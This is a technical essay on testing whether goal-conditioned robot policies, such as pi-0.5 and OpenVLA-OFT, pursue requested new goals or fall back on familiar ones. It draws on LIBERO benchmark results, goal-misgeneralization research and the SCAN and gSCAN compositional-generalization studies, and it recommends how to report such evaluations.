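# Testing whether an agent pursues a new goal or falls back on a familiar one

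## What is being tested, and the terms needed

A goal-conditioned agent is a machine-learning system that receives a description of what it should achieve (coordinates, an image, a written instruction) along with its observations of the world. One trained agent can then pursue many goals, including goals that never came up in its training. When it fails at one of those, it is hard to tell why. The agent may lack a skill the new goal requires, or it may have the skill but use it to pursue a goal it already knows. More grasping practice will not help a robot that grasps well but takes the wrong object.

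Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) give a plain case in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They took robots that had learned to handle one particular object in each scene, left the scene unchanged, and asked for a different object that was in view and within reach. On physical robots in six scenes, a control system called pi-0.5 went for the requested object in 10.8% of trials and for the old one in 80.8%. It completed the job with the old object in 74.2% of all trials and with the requested object in 5.8%. Another system, GR00T N1.7, went for the old object in 94.2% of trials.

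### The basic terms

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, usually written as a probability distribution π(a | s, g) over actions a, given the current observation s and the goal g. For robots that follow language, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists the inputs as camera images, the instruction, and readings of the robot's own joints. The output is normally a chunk of the next several actions. Such a policy is called a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, if it is built from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. Writing the policy as π(a | s, g) does not guarantee that the actions depend on g, because a function need not use every argument.

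An *episode* is one run of the agent, from a starting state until it finishes the task or runs out of time. The *success rate* is the share of episodes in which the agent achieves the requested goal. A *familiar goal* is one the agent trained on, often one that came up frequently or belonged to a particular scene. A *held-out goal* is a goal, or a pairing of a goal with a scene, that the experimenters exclude from training and use only for testing. It can involve an object the agent saw in training. In the simulated half of Jiang and colleagues' tests, every object the robot might have to pick up had appeared somewhere in training, and only the request for it in that scene was new.

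An example illustrates the remaining terms. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) set three identical white cups in front of a robot arm and trained pi-0.5 on twenty demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one each of picking up the left and right cups. Then they asked for the left cup ten times. The arm went to the middle cup in eight episodes and lifted it every time. In the other two, it went to the left cup and lifted it once.

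The middle cup is the *default goal*, the familiar goal that the agent pursues in a scene when the requested goal does not steer it. The eight episodes that ended with the middle cup in the gripper are cases of *default-goal collapse*, the competent pursuit of a default goal when the user requested a different one. *Faithful pursuit* is behaviour that aims at the requested goal and changes when the request changes, whether or not it succeeds. The episode in which the arm reached for the left cup but failed to lift it is evidence of faithful pursuit, although a success rate counts it as a failure along with the eight collapses. *Inability* is failure to reach a requested goal because the agent lacks the skill, not because it is pursuing something else.

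Experimenters can look for a default goal by removing the request or making it uninformative. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced a robot's instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with a meaningless string such as "xxx", and the robot still took the salad dressing, with nearly the same motions. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) gave six trained policies an empty instruction, "do something" and "xxx", and each policy favoured one task of its own under all three. Behaviour under a blank request only partly predicts behaviour under a real one. Fang and colleagues mapped where pi-0.5 closed its gripper and found that its grasps centred on the object from training when it had no instruction, but were spread over that object and the requested one when the instruction was real but unfamiliar.

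### Failure of capability and failure of goal

The distinction behind these terms comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by receiving reward for good outcomes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) pointed out that an agent can fail in two ways in an unfamiliar situation. It may stop acting sensibly, which is a failure of capability, or it may keep its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which they call *goal misgeneralization*. Their game-playing agent, for example, dodged every obstacle but ran past the coin to the end of the level, where the coin had always been in training. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path, one in which the agent is maximising some reward and one in which it is a mechanism with no objective. If reward is low and the goal-seeking explanation fits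 better on average, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. They argue that this requires training varied enough to build robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but diverges from it afterwards.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot around a simulated landscape. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made the outcome worse.

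Shah and colleagues also use the term goal misgeneralization only if the agent was capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting. They count an agent as capable if bringing out the skill would take little tuning compared with learning it from scratch. They call this definition provisional, which seems unavoidable for now. They attribute a goal to an agent if its behaviour can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, without assuming any inner representation or desire.

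Default-goal collapse is a failure of goal in this sense, in agents that receive the goal as an input. The coin-chasing agent, by contrast, had one fixed objective and no request to disregard. The definition is also less strict than Shah and colleagues' on one point, because it requires competence at the default goal but not at the requested one. A robot that lifts the familiar cup flawlessly but is unable to lift the other one has collapsed to its default goal, though Shah and colleagues would not call this goal misgeneralization. Observing the collapse alone therefore does not show whether the agent had the skill to achieve the requested goal.

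### LIBERO and the policies that recur

Much of the evidence on robots comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a single Franka robot arm. Its four main suites have ten tasks each and differ in how closely the scene is tied to the task. According to the templates in *PriorVLA* (2026), the robot always moves an object to a target in LIBERO-Spatial, but the object's starting place varies. The black bowl, for example, may start on the stove, on a ramekin or in the middle of the table. In LIBERO-Object, the robot puts a different grocery item, such as ketchup or milk, into a container in each task. LIBERO-Goal keeps the same arrangement of objects and changes the task, so the same image can come with an instruction to put the bowl in the drawer or on the stove. LIBERO-Long tasks combine several steps in sequence.

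The standard test uses the tasks from the training demonstrations, usually with fifty episodes per task, and current policies get close to perfect scores. *Learning Skills from Historical Action Trajectories* (2026) reports 50 successes out of 50 on each of the ten LIBERO-Object tasks. Researchers who want to know whether a policy follows its instruction therefore change the benchmark, as Fang and colleagues did in LIBERO-CF, which pairs new instructions with the old scenes.

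Four policies come up again and again:

- OpenVLA-OFT has 7 billion parameters and learned from Open X-Embodiment, a large pooled collection of robot data, before its training on LIBERO.
- pi-0 has 3 billion parameters, builds on the vision-language model PaliGemma, and produces actions by flow matching, which turns random noise into a chunk of movements in small steps.
- pi-0.5 is an improved pi-0 that also learned from data with no robot in them.
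- GR00T (versions N1 and N1.7) pairs a vision-language module, which interprets the images and the instruction, with a separate network that generates the movements.

### Why a goal input can go unused

It is natural to suppose that a policy that receives the instruction will use it. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain why training may give it almost no reason to. People who collect robot data tend to set up a scene and repeat one task in it many times, so a cabinet in the picture nearly always means "open the cabinet". Write v for the picture, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. The information that instruction and action carry about each other, once the picture is known, is

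I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v),

where H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after one has seen the picture. If every scene comes with exactly one task, nothing remains, H(ℓ | v) is zero, and the left-hand side has to be zero too. In such data the instruction cannot improve the prediction of the action, and the policy π(a | v, ℓ) can shrink to p(a | v), the actions that are usual in this scene, at no cost. With ten equally common tasks in one scene the ceiling would be log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, and a policy that ignored the instruction would pay for it at once.

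*APT* (2026) makes a similar point in terms of the training loss, the error that training reduces. A policy that also reads the instruction can reach the same loss as a policy that sees only pictures, or a lower one. The difference between the two losses pushes the network to use language, and it is very small when the scene already reveals the task.

Two groups checked this on LIBERO. Lian and colleagues trained a policy that never saw instructions and compared it with a normal one. Fang and colleagues tested already trained policies with the instruction removed. Each table cell gives the success rate in per cent with the instruction, then without it.

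| Policy | Source | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-4B-GR00T | Lian and colleagues | 97.8 / 90.2 | 98.8 / 99.6 | 92.0 / 86.0 | 97.4 / 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fang and colleagues | 97.6 / 83.2 | 98.4 / 98.2 | 94.5 / 85.0 | 97.9 / 10.0 |
| pi-0.5 | Fang and colleagues | 98.8 / 68.2 | 98.2 / 56.6 | 92.4 / 71.6 | 98.0 / 10.2 |
| pi-0 | Fang and colleagues | 96.8 / 28.0 | 98.8 / 26.8 | 85.2 / 15.6 | 95.8 / 3.4 |

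On LIBERO-Object, the first two policies do as well without an instruction as with one. On LIBERO-Goal, where the picture does not show which task is wanted, three of the four policies drop to about 10% without an instruction. A policy that competently carried out one of the ten tasks regardless of the request would score roughly the same.

The table also shows that the effect varies in degree. Both pi policies do much worse without language, especially pi-0. Instructions also helped on more varied data. On two large collections of real robot recordings, Lian and colleagues' policy reached a training loss of 0.13 without instructions, against 0.08 for the full policy. They call these losses comparable, which seems generous, since the first is about 60% higher.

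A policy can depend on its instruction without following it. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instructions in LIBERO-Object with random sentences, pi-0.5's success rate on the original tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, so the words did have an effect. But when the instruction named another object in the scene, the policy still went for the original object in 86.5% of trials. Sensitivity to wording is therefore too weak a test, and the definition of faithful pursuit requires behaviour that aims at the new goal.

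### Other names for the same behaviour

"Default-goal collapse" describes behaviour an observer can see, without claiming a cause. The robotics literature has several related terms. Fang and colleagues use *counterfactual failures* for cases where a VLA receives an instruction it has had little training on in that scene and falls back on a well-learned task or a frequently seen object, which is default-goal collapse in one kind of agent. Their term *vision shortcut* names the suspected cause, reliance on cues in the scene instead of the instruction. They trace it to demonstrations that cover only a few of the tasks a scene allows, and perhaps also to the input, in which hundreds or thousands of visual tokens outnumber a few dozen language tokens. Jiang and colleagues' *scene-conditioned behavioral prior* is the standing preference for the scene's original target, close to what Lian and colleagues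 write as p(a | v).

Some returns to old habits don't fit these names. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, kept LIBERO-Object scenes unchanged, requested a different object, and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT and two smaller policies went where the scene's original task would have taken them. pi-0, its variant pi-0-FAST and, in most episodes, pi-0.5 went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scenes, although it now stood elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues call this an *instruction shortcut*. The finding for pi-0.5 does not fit easily with Jiang and colleagues' 86.5% on the same suite. Scoring may explain part of the gap, because Jiang and colleagues counted which object the arm committed to, and an arm heading for a place learned in training may grasp whatever now stands there.

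The instruction shortcut also fits the terminology poorly. The request steers the arm, so this is not collapse to the scene's default goal, but the arm does not go to the requested object, so it is not faithful pursuit either. An experimenter who changed the request and checked only whether the behaviour changed would pass these policies. The experimenter would also need to record where the arm went to see that it was reaching for a location memorized in training.

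## How an average success rate hides an agent that ignores its goal

Most evaluations count the episodes in which the agent completed the requested task and report the average, without recording where the arm went. An agent that ignores its goal can still score well, because most test episodes may have familiar goals and because pursuing one goal sometimes fulfils a request for another.

### Averaging over familiar and held-out goals

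Suppose an evaluator runs 80 episodes with familiar goals and 20 with held-out ones. The agent succeeds in 76 of the familiar episodes (95%) and 2 of the held-out ones (10%), so its overall success rate is 78%. An agent that succeeded 78% of the time on both kinds of goal would get the same score but be much more useful to anyone with a new request.

If h is the share of held-out episodes, the average is

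success = (1 − h) × familiar success + h × held-out success.

With h = 0.2, held-out goals account for only a fifth of the average. If the agent lost both of its held-out successes but improved from 95% to 97.5% on familiar goals, it would still score 78%.

*LIBERO-PRO* points out that the test tasks in the standard LIBERO test are the training tasks with only slight shifts in the starting positions, so h is zero. A score near 100% on that test therefore doesn't show whether an agent can pursue held-out goals. Benchmarks that include new tasks can still average over very uneven results. In *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, the best performer, pi-0.5, reached 64.0% on the spatial tests of compositional generalization (familiar elements in new combinations) but only 21.2% on the task tests.

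### Fulfilling the request by accident

An *accidental success* is an episode that counts as a success although the agent was pursuing another goal. The game-playing agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level, for example, would still collect a coin that happened to lie in its path. Let p be the share of episodes in which the agent pursues the requested goal, c its completion rate when it does, and o the chance that pursuing the default goal satisfies the request. Then

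success = p × c + (1 − p) × o.

Another invented agent pursues the request in 20% of episodes (p = 0.2) and succeeds in 90% of those (c = 0.9). If its default goal happens to satisfy the request in half of the remaining episodes, its overall success rate is 0.18 + 0.40, or 58%. If that happens in only 2% of them, the rate is 0.18 + 0.016, or 19.6%. The agent ignores the request equally often in both tests, and only the choice of episodes differs. An agent with the same c that pursued the request in 64% of episodes, and never satisfied it through the default goal, would also score about 58%.

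Solving for p gives p = (success − o) / (c − o). As o approaches c, the denominator approaches zero and the success rate depends less and less on p. o equals c when an evaluator requests a familiar goal in its usual scene, because the default goal is then the requested goal. The agent gets the same score whether or not it uses the request. The formula assumes that the agent always pursues one of the two goals, but real agents sometimes pursue neither.

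*DeRail* (2026), a study of robots that receive a new instruction partway through a task, includes an example of accidental success. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers replaced every camera image with one uniform colour. Success fell to zero or close to it almost everywhere, but on LIBERO-Goal pi-0 still scored 6.8% and pi-0.5 scored 7.4%. In the successful episodes, the arm kept moving towards the stove while turning in a nearly fixed direction, and sometimes it bumped the knob, which satisfied the condition for "turn on the stove". pi-0.5's 7.4% amounts to 37 successes in 500 episodes, 50 of which asked for the stove. If all 37 were stove episodes, as the description suggests, a table by task would show 74% on one task and zero on the other nine, and a reader who hadn't seen the video could mistake the 74% for skill.

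*Position* (Chen, Manchester and Chen, 2026) makes a broader version of the argument. It divides a VLA's work into semantic mapping, which extracts the task from the image and instruction, and physical action decision, which selects movements that suit the weight, friction and shape of objects. A robot can succeed because of either one, or merely because the training and test data overlap. It can fail because it misread the task or because it couldn't carry it out. Scoring a task in stages shows where the robot failed but not why, since a robot that fails at the grasp may have misunderstood the request or may grasp badly.

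The argument is conceptual, and its two categories don't fit default-goal collapse well. It classifies doing the wrong task as a misinterpretation, but a robot could in principle interpret the request correctly and still carry out the old task. The proposed remedy, varying one factor at a time under controlled conditions, applies to goals as well as physics.

### Removing or corrupting the goal

The simplest controlled variation is to repeat the same episodes with a blank or meaningless goal, changing nothing else, and score them against the original task. This should be the first check on any goal-conditioned agent, since it needs no new scenes or scoring code. The agent then has no goal to pursue, so p is zero and the remaining success rate is an estimate of o.

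Fang and colleagues' results on LIBERO show that a model can keep much of its success rate without an instruction. When the instruction was removed, OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate over the four suites fell from 97.1% to 69.1%, pi-0.5's from 96.9% to 51.7% and pi-0's from 94.2% to 18.5%. These averages have the same defect as the invented 78%, because they pool suites as different as LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal.

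On LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene, a policy can score at most about 10% without an instruction. If it completes task j with probability q_j, whichever task is requested, its average over ten equally frequent requests is (q₁ + … + q₁₀) / 10. An episode normally completes at most one task, so the probabilities add up to at most 1 and the score can hardly exceed 10%. OpenVLA-OFT (10.0%) and pi-0.5 (10.2%) reach that limit, which means that they completed some task in nearly every episode. pi-0's 3.4% suggests that it completed one in only about a third of episodes.

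*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) confirmed this by checking the success conditions of every task in the scene, not only the requested one. When OpenVLA-OFT was given gibberish or an empty string on LIBERO-Goal, it carried out one default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on the stove. It completed the requested task in 10 to 13% of episodes, only when that task happened to be the default. *Let It Be Simple* (2026), which tests a much smaller policy, reports a success rate of 8.8% on the same suite without language.

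Since c cannot exceed 1, the estimate of o implies that p is at least (success − o) / (1 − o). For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal, that is (0.979 − 0.100) / 0.900, so the policy pursued the request in at least 98% of episodes. On LIBERO-Object, the minimum is (0.984 − 0.982) / 0.018, or 11%, but the 0.2-point difference in the numerator is only one episode in 500, so the true share could be almost anything. This calculation assumes that the agent falls back on the same behaviour under a real request as under a blank one, which is only roughly true.

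### Choosing what to put in place of the goal

An evaluator learns little by only rewording the instruction, because an agent that understands every wording and an agent that ignores the instruction will both keep their scores. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of disturbance, including camera angle, lighting and more elaborate wording. New wording lowered success by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest effect of the seven, and OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points. That policy might have understood the new sentences, picked out keywords, or ignored the instruction. Fei and colleagues thought keywords unlikely, because the policy also coped with rewordings that replaced them.

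Fei and colleagues then blanked the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed, and they concluded that the policy behaves more like one that maps images to actions without language. One of the ten policies, the original OpenVLA, lost 49.7 points from rewording alone, so their summary that models tend to ignore instructions completely overstates the result. They also write that blank instructions caused a significant drop only on LIBERO-Long, but Fang and colleagues found that the same policy lost less than ten points there and that its success collapsed on LIBERO-Goal. Xie and Alanwar, citing Fei and colleagues' study, also place the large loss on LIBERO-Goal.

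A sentence unrelated to the task is a harsher test than a paraphrase. *HumanoidToolBench* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) used both to test a simulated humanoid robot that has to choose and use a tool. The researchers trained GR00T N1.7 on 1,593 demonstrations and placed it in one fixed scene with two ice blocks to break. In 100 runs per instruction, it succeeded 77% of the time when told "Pick the tool and break the ice blocks", 70% with a paraphrase, and 84% when told "The weather is nice today". The difference between 77% and 84% is within the range of chance for 100 runs, so it isn't evidence that the unrelated sentence improved performance. In successful runs, the right arm's joints followed broadly similar paths under all three instructions.

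*DeRail* gave five policies the command "remain still", which a robot can obey only by failing the original task. Over 500 episodes per suite, average success ranged from 19.3% (pi-0) to 60.3% (OpenVLA-OFT), but on LIBERO-Goal alone it ranged from 1.6% to 12.8%. These figures understate how often the robots kept working, because an episode counts as a failure if the robot does a different task. In many LIBERO-Object episodes, the robot performed a recognizable task other than the original one.

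The policies may have kept moving because they had never learned what "remain still" means. To test this, the researchers trained OpenVLA-OFT on 100 short demonstrations of staying still, mixed with ordinary ones, and then gave the command partway through a task. Over the next 100 steps, the gripper travelled 41 cm on average, and it moved more than 10 cm in all 50 runs. This only partly rules out that explanation, because stopping an action already under way may be harder than never starting it.

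An evaluator can also keep the instruction the same and change or remove the object it refers to. Besides corrupting the instruction, *LIBERO-PRO* replaced the target object with an unrelated one, moved it, or took it away, and the robot's path stayed nearly the same each time. When alphabet soup replaced the salad dressing, the robot grasped the soup. When the object was gone, the robot closed its gripper on air. These observations come from individual episodes, so they are better evidence that this behavior can occur than of how often it does.

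In *LIBERO-PRO*, the success of OpenVLA and pi-0 fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and pi-0.5's fell to zero at roughly 0.4 units. The results on wording are less consistent, since the paper describes the policies both as indifferent to nonsense and as severely sensitive to slight paraphrases. Still, changes to the object can show whether a robot uses the image to find it, which blanking the instruction cannot. A robot that grasps at an empty spot is not using the image this way, and may be replaying a movement triggered by the general look of the scene.

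### What surviving success leaves open

If an agent still succeeds when the goal is removed, it did not need the goal in those episodes, but it may still use the goal in episodes where it does need it. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Each scene in their training data determined the task, so a fair test of instruction following would need an instruction that conflicts with the scene.

Xie and Alanwar's results show that the check can mislead when used alone. They trained a single OpenVLA-OFT policy on all four LIBERO suites and gave it unreadable instructions. It succeeded in 100% of episodes on LIBERO-Object, 82 to 86% on LIBERO-Spatial and 10% on LIBERO-Goal. They then gave the same policy readable instructions for a different task in the same scene. It carried them out in 98% of episodes in the LIBERO-Goal scene, but in none in the LIBERO-Object scenes. An evaluator who saw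 only the 100% figure for LIBERO-Object might therefore wrongly conclude that the policy ignores instructions in every scene.

A fall in success is also ambiguous. On LIBERO-Object, the layout already identifies the task, so an unreadable instruction takes away no information that the policy needs. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, pi-0.5's success still fell to between 62 and 72%, apparently because the odd input disrupted the policy, not because it lacked a goal. Random sentences lowered the success of all four policies that Jiang and colleagues tested, both on LIBERO and on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, and some of those losses may have the same cause.

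*TurboVLA* (2026) reports that its policy's average success rate on LIBERO fell from 97.6% to 68.5% without language, almost exactly the drop Fang and colleagues found for OpenVLA-OFT. *TurboVLA* treats its result as establishing that instructions matter, while Fang and colleagues treat theirs as evidence of a vision shortcut. The average alone allows both interpretations, and each fits some of the LIBERO suites.

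The result is easier to interpret when the scene does not reveal the task. *MESA* (2026), a robot benchmark, varies the objects and their positions widely between episodes. When *MESA* replaced each instruction with a random one from the benchmark, pi-0.5's success rate fell substantially, and the model succeeded only when it happened to guess the right task. Accidental success could therefore contribute little to its score with the correct instructions.

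### What to report in place of one average

An evaluator should report familiar and held-out goals in separate rows, with the number of episodes in each. Each row should show how often the agent completed the requested goal, how often it completed the default goal instead, and how often it completed neither. It should also include the success rate with the goal removed. Breaking the results down by task would expose cases like the stove knob.

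Fang and colleagues' tables are a good model. For each suite, they report how often the arm touched the right object and how often it completed the job, both for the requested task and for the task from training. A reader can therefore tell whether the arm chose the wrong cup or chose the right one and dropped it. Anyone reporting a "faithful rate" or "default rate" should likewise specify whether it counts pursuit or completion, because the two can differ widely.

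Jang and colleagues record events within each episode, such as which object the robot touched first and whether it lifted the suitable tool. These records can reveal mistakes that the success rate misses. When they added a decoy, a tool that looks plausible but does not suit the job, GR00T N1.7's success rate rose slightly, from 36.0% to 39.0%, but the share of episodes in which it touched the right tool first fell from 87.3% to 77.2%.

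For the invented test with 78% success, a fuller report might look like this. The last three columns are invented too.

| Goals | Episodes | Completed the requested goal | Completed the default goal instead | Completed neither | Completed the requested goal with the request removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80 | 76 | not applicable (same goal) | 4 | 74 |
| Held-out | 20 | 2 | 15 | 3 | 1 |

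The agent's successes on familiar goals fell only from 76 to 74 when the request was removed, so they are weak evidence that it follows requests. In 15 of its 18 failures on held-out goals, the agent competently completed the default goal instead. Its two successes on held-out goals are also weak evidence, since it managed one without a request.

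## Choosing which goals to hold out of training

The choice of held-out goal affects how evaluators should interpret both failure and success. If a robot has never met the word "whisk", its failure to fetch one isn't evidence that it ignores requests. Nor can evaluators treat success as evidence that an agent can pursue new goals if the supposedly new goal appeared in the training data under another name. They can guard against both mistakes by counting what the training data contain.

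### Counting goals, parts and pairings

The evaluator counts how often each goal occurs in training, how often each component of a goal occurs (an object, a colour, a verb), and how often each goal occurs in each scene. Suppose a robot trains on 150 demonstrations in a kitchen, with a mug, a bowl and a spoon within reach in every scene:

| Scene | Fetch the mug | Fetch the bowl | Fetch the spoon |
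|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Table | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Shelf | 25 | 25 | 0 |

Each zero marks a possible test, but some are better than others. The robot has fetched the mug 65 times, so if it fails to fetch the mug from the table, the reason probably isn't a lack of practice with mugs. It has fetched the spoon only ten times, so it could easily fail with the spoon because it lacks the skill.

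Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, a benchmark for instruction following, condense the count of tasks per scene into one number, the *scene entropy*:

H = −Σ p(s) Σ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s),

where the first sum runs over scenes s and the second over tasks t, p(s) is the share of demonstrations recorded in scene s, and p(t | s) is the share of those that carry out task t. This is Lian and colleagues' H(ℓ | v), counted over tasks and scenes instead of instructions and pictures. In the kitchen it is 0.72 bits at the sink, 0 at the table and 1 at the shelf, or 0.57 on average. Guo and colleagues get 0 bits for LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object, 0.2 for LIBERO-Long and 3.32 for LIBERO-Goal. Their own training set, with 75 tasks in six starting scenes, has 3.78.

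### Naming the default before the test

For each test scene, the evaluator should write down the expected default goal. At the table, it is fetching the bowl, and at the sink, it is probably fetching the mug. At the shelf, the goals are equally common in training, so counting can't identify the default. The same is true of LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks, and only runs with a blank instruction revealed that OpenVLA-OFT favours the stove. It also helps to note where the requested object stood during training, because some policies go there even after the object has moved.

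The experimenter has to predict which familiar goal the agent will fall back on before running the test, because almost any wrong grasp looks like a familiar goal in hindsight. In a scene with five objects, an arm that misses the requested one and takes another at random will take the predicted object a quarter of the time. If 25% of the wrong grasps are of that object, this is therefore no evidence that the agent is falling back on a familiar goal, whereas 80% would be strong evidence.

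### How far from training to go

A held-out goal can differ from the training goals by more or less, and each step away adds possible explanations for a failure.

| What is new | Example | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| The pairing of goal and scene | Fetch the mug from the table | The agent pursues the scene's default, goes where the mug used to stand, or cannot cope with the layout |
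| The combination of known parts | Fetch the red bowl, after training on red mugs and white bowls | Any of these, or the agent cannot tell which object the phrase refers to |
| An object or word | Fetch the whisk | Any of these, or the agent does not know what a whisk is or how to grip one |

An evaluator who suspects default-goal collapse should start with new pairings, because they leave the fewest other explanations for a failure. Fang and colleagues' LIBERO-CF mostly uses goals of this kind. Testing new objects and words is useful to anyone who wants to give the agent new requests, but failure on those tests is weak evidence that the agent ignores its goal.

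In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured how success falls as tests differ more from training. They trained five policies on 600 tasks in 100 scenes and tested them at five levels. The best policy, pi-0.5, succeeded in 65.2% of episodes at the first level (small shifts in position), 53.2% at the second (larger shifts), 36.0% at the third (rearranged objects), 24.1% at the fourth (changed appearances together with new objects) and 18.0% at the fifth (reworded instructions). At the fourth level, it succeeded in 28.9% of episodes when the scene contained lookalikes of the target but only 7.2% with objects it had never seen.

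Each level keeps the changes from the levels below it, so a robot that fails with a new object may have failed because of the rearranged layout. The levels show how quickly a policy becomes less useful as changes accumulate, but to find the cause of a failure, the evaluator should change one thing at a time.

### Holding out combinations of words

Researchers have studied new combinations of known parts most thoroughly in small artificial languages, where they control every training example. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. "Jump twice", for example, means JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means LTURN JUMP. There is no scene, so the command alone determines the goal. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent neural networks, which read the command one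 word at a time, and chose the held-out commands in several ways.

After training on a random four fifths of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. But a random split is an easy test. Even when the network trained on only 2% of all commands, every test phrase that didn't contain "and" or "after" had also occurred in training, eight times on average. The network's accuracy was about 54% after training on 2% of the commands and about 93% after training on 4%.

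A harder split held out every command that combined "jump" with other words. The training data included "jump" only by itself, but "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations. The best network got 1.2% of the held-out commands right. The same procedure with "turn left" gave 90.3%.

The difference comes from how many contexts each action appeared in during training. Both commands occurred only by themselves, but the action LTURN also occurred in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP occurred only in the answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni repeated the "jump" command until it filled about a tenth of the training, but this did not make up for the lack of variety. Adding different combinations of "jump" to the training did help, and accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3% with 8 of them, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. An evaluator should therefore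 count the different contexts in which each word and each action occurs, as well as the number of occurrences.

Lake and Baroni also held out all commands that require more than 22 actions. The best network got 20.8% of them right, but 60.2% when the experimenters kept it from stopping before the correct length. Many of its failures came from stopping too early, which shows a lack of skill at long sequences rather than a preference for another goal.

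A single held-out verb is a narrow basis for conclusions about composition. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. The follow-up *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) held out phrases such as "jump around right", whose words the network had seen in other phrases. It found considerably more generalization than the original study, but the network still did not master the rules.

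### Holding out combinations of properties

Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) set these commands in a grid world in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*. In their benchmark, gSCAN, an agent on a six-by-six grid receives a command such as "walk to the small red circle" and has to produce the whole action sequence. The correct sequence now depends on where the objects are. They held out several kinds of combination from a single training set of more than 300,000 demonstrations.

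To hold out a goal, the evaluator has to record how often each object is the target in training, how often it is in the background, and which words refer to it. For example, the agent often saw red squares during training, but only as background objects. Its targets included red circles and squares of other colours. At test time it had to go to a red square, so the colour, the shape and the object itself were familiar, and only the object's role as a goal was new. Yellow squares were the target 16,725 times in training, but the commands always called them "the square", "the small square" or "the big square", never "the yellow square". Counting how often yellow squares occur would not reveal that this phrase is new.

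In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (2021), Qiu, Hu and colleagues later trained a Transformer on the same data, with attention running in both directions between the text and the grid. The table gives the percentage of action sequences that were exactly correct.

| Held out of training | Baseline of Ruis and colleagues | Transformer of Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing systematic (random split) | 97.7 | 99.95 |
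| Yellow squares named by colour | 55.0 | 99.9 |
| Red squares as targets | 23.5 | 99.3 |
| Targets to the south-west | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Medium-small circles called "small" | 35.0 | 99.0 |
| Pushing one size of heavy square | 92.5 | 99.98 |
| "Cautiously", after a single example | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pulling while spinning | 22.7 | 22.2 |

Across the baseline's three training runs, its results for yellow and red squares had standard deviations of 39 and 22 percentage points, so someone who trained the network only once could have reported either near-success or near-failure.

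Ruis and colleagues found that the 35% for "small" probably reflected guesswork rather than partial understanding. When a command gave colour, size and shape, their generator always placed exactly two objects of that colour and shape on the grid. An agent that ignored "small" would be right half the time, and the baseline was right in 53% of those cases. With "red square", the baseline was right 8.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for choosing an object at random. An agent that avoids objects that were never targets in training would score below chance, though navigation errors could also contribute. The evaluator therefore needs to know what guessing would score on each held-out goal.

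Ruis and colleagues also tried a method that creates extra training examples by exchanging phrases that occur in similar contexts. It raised the result for red squares to 78.8%. But exchanging "red circle" and "yellow square" produces examples about red squares, so the combination was no longer fully held out. The evaluator should repeat the count after any such augmentation.

The Transformer succeeded with the same training data, so the baseline had failed even though the data contained enough evidence to learn what a red square is. Coverage still mattered, because on most splits the Transformer performed markedly worse with less than about 40% of the training examples. An agent's failure on a new combination therefore reveals something about that agent and its training, but doesn't show that the combination is too hard.

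Success on held-out commands also doesn't settle whether an agent composes meanings. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) argue in *ReaSCAN* that gSCAN is so constrained that an agent can succeed without interpreting commands compositionally, and that many details of the commands are unnecessary. They built a benchmark that requires reasoning about several objects and their relations, and it was substantially harder for both models they tested. Qiu and colleagues also added distractors, using commands such as "a blue square next to a red circle". Their Transformer got 94.7% on a random split but 49.5% when the target was south-west of the other object, a relation it had not trained on. A version without two-way attention got 87.1% on that split, although it had done far worse than the full model on gSCAN's held-out squares. A ranking of agents based on one held-out combination may therefore reverse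 on another.

### Familiar errors and scattered errors

A network that scores 1.2% on "jump" commands might answer "jump twice" with WALK WALK, the correct output for the familiar command "walk twice", or with a jumble that matches no command. Both errors lower accuracy equally, but only the first resembles default-goal collapse.

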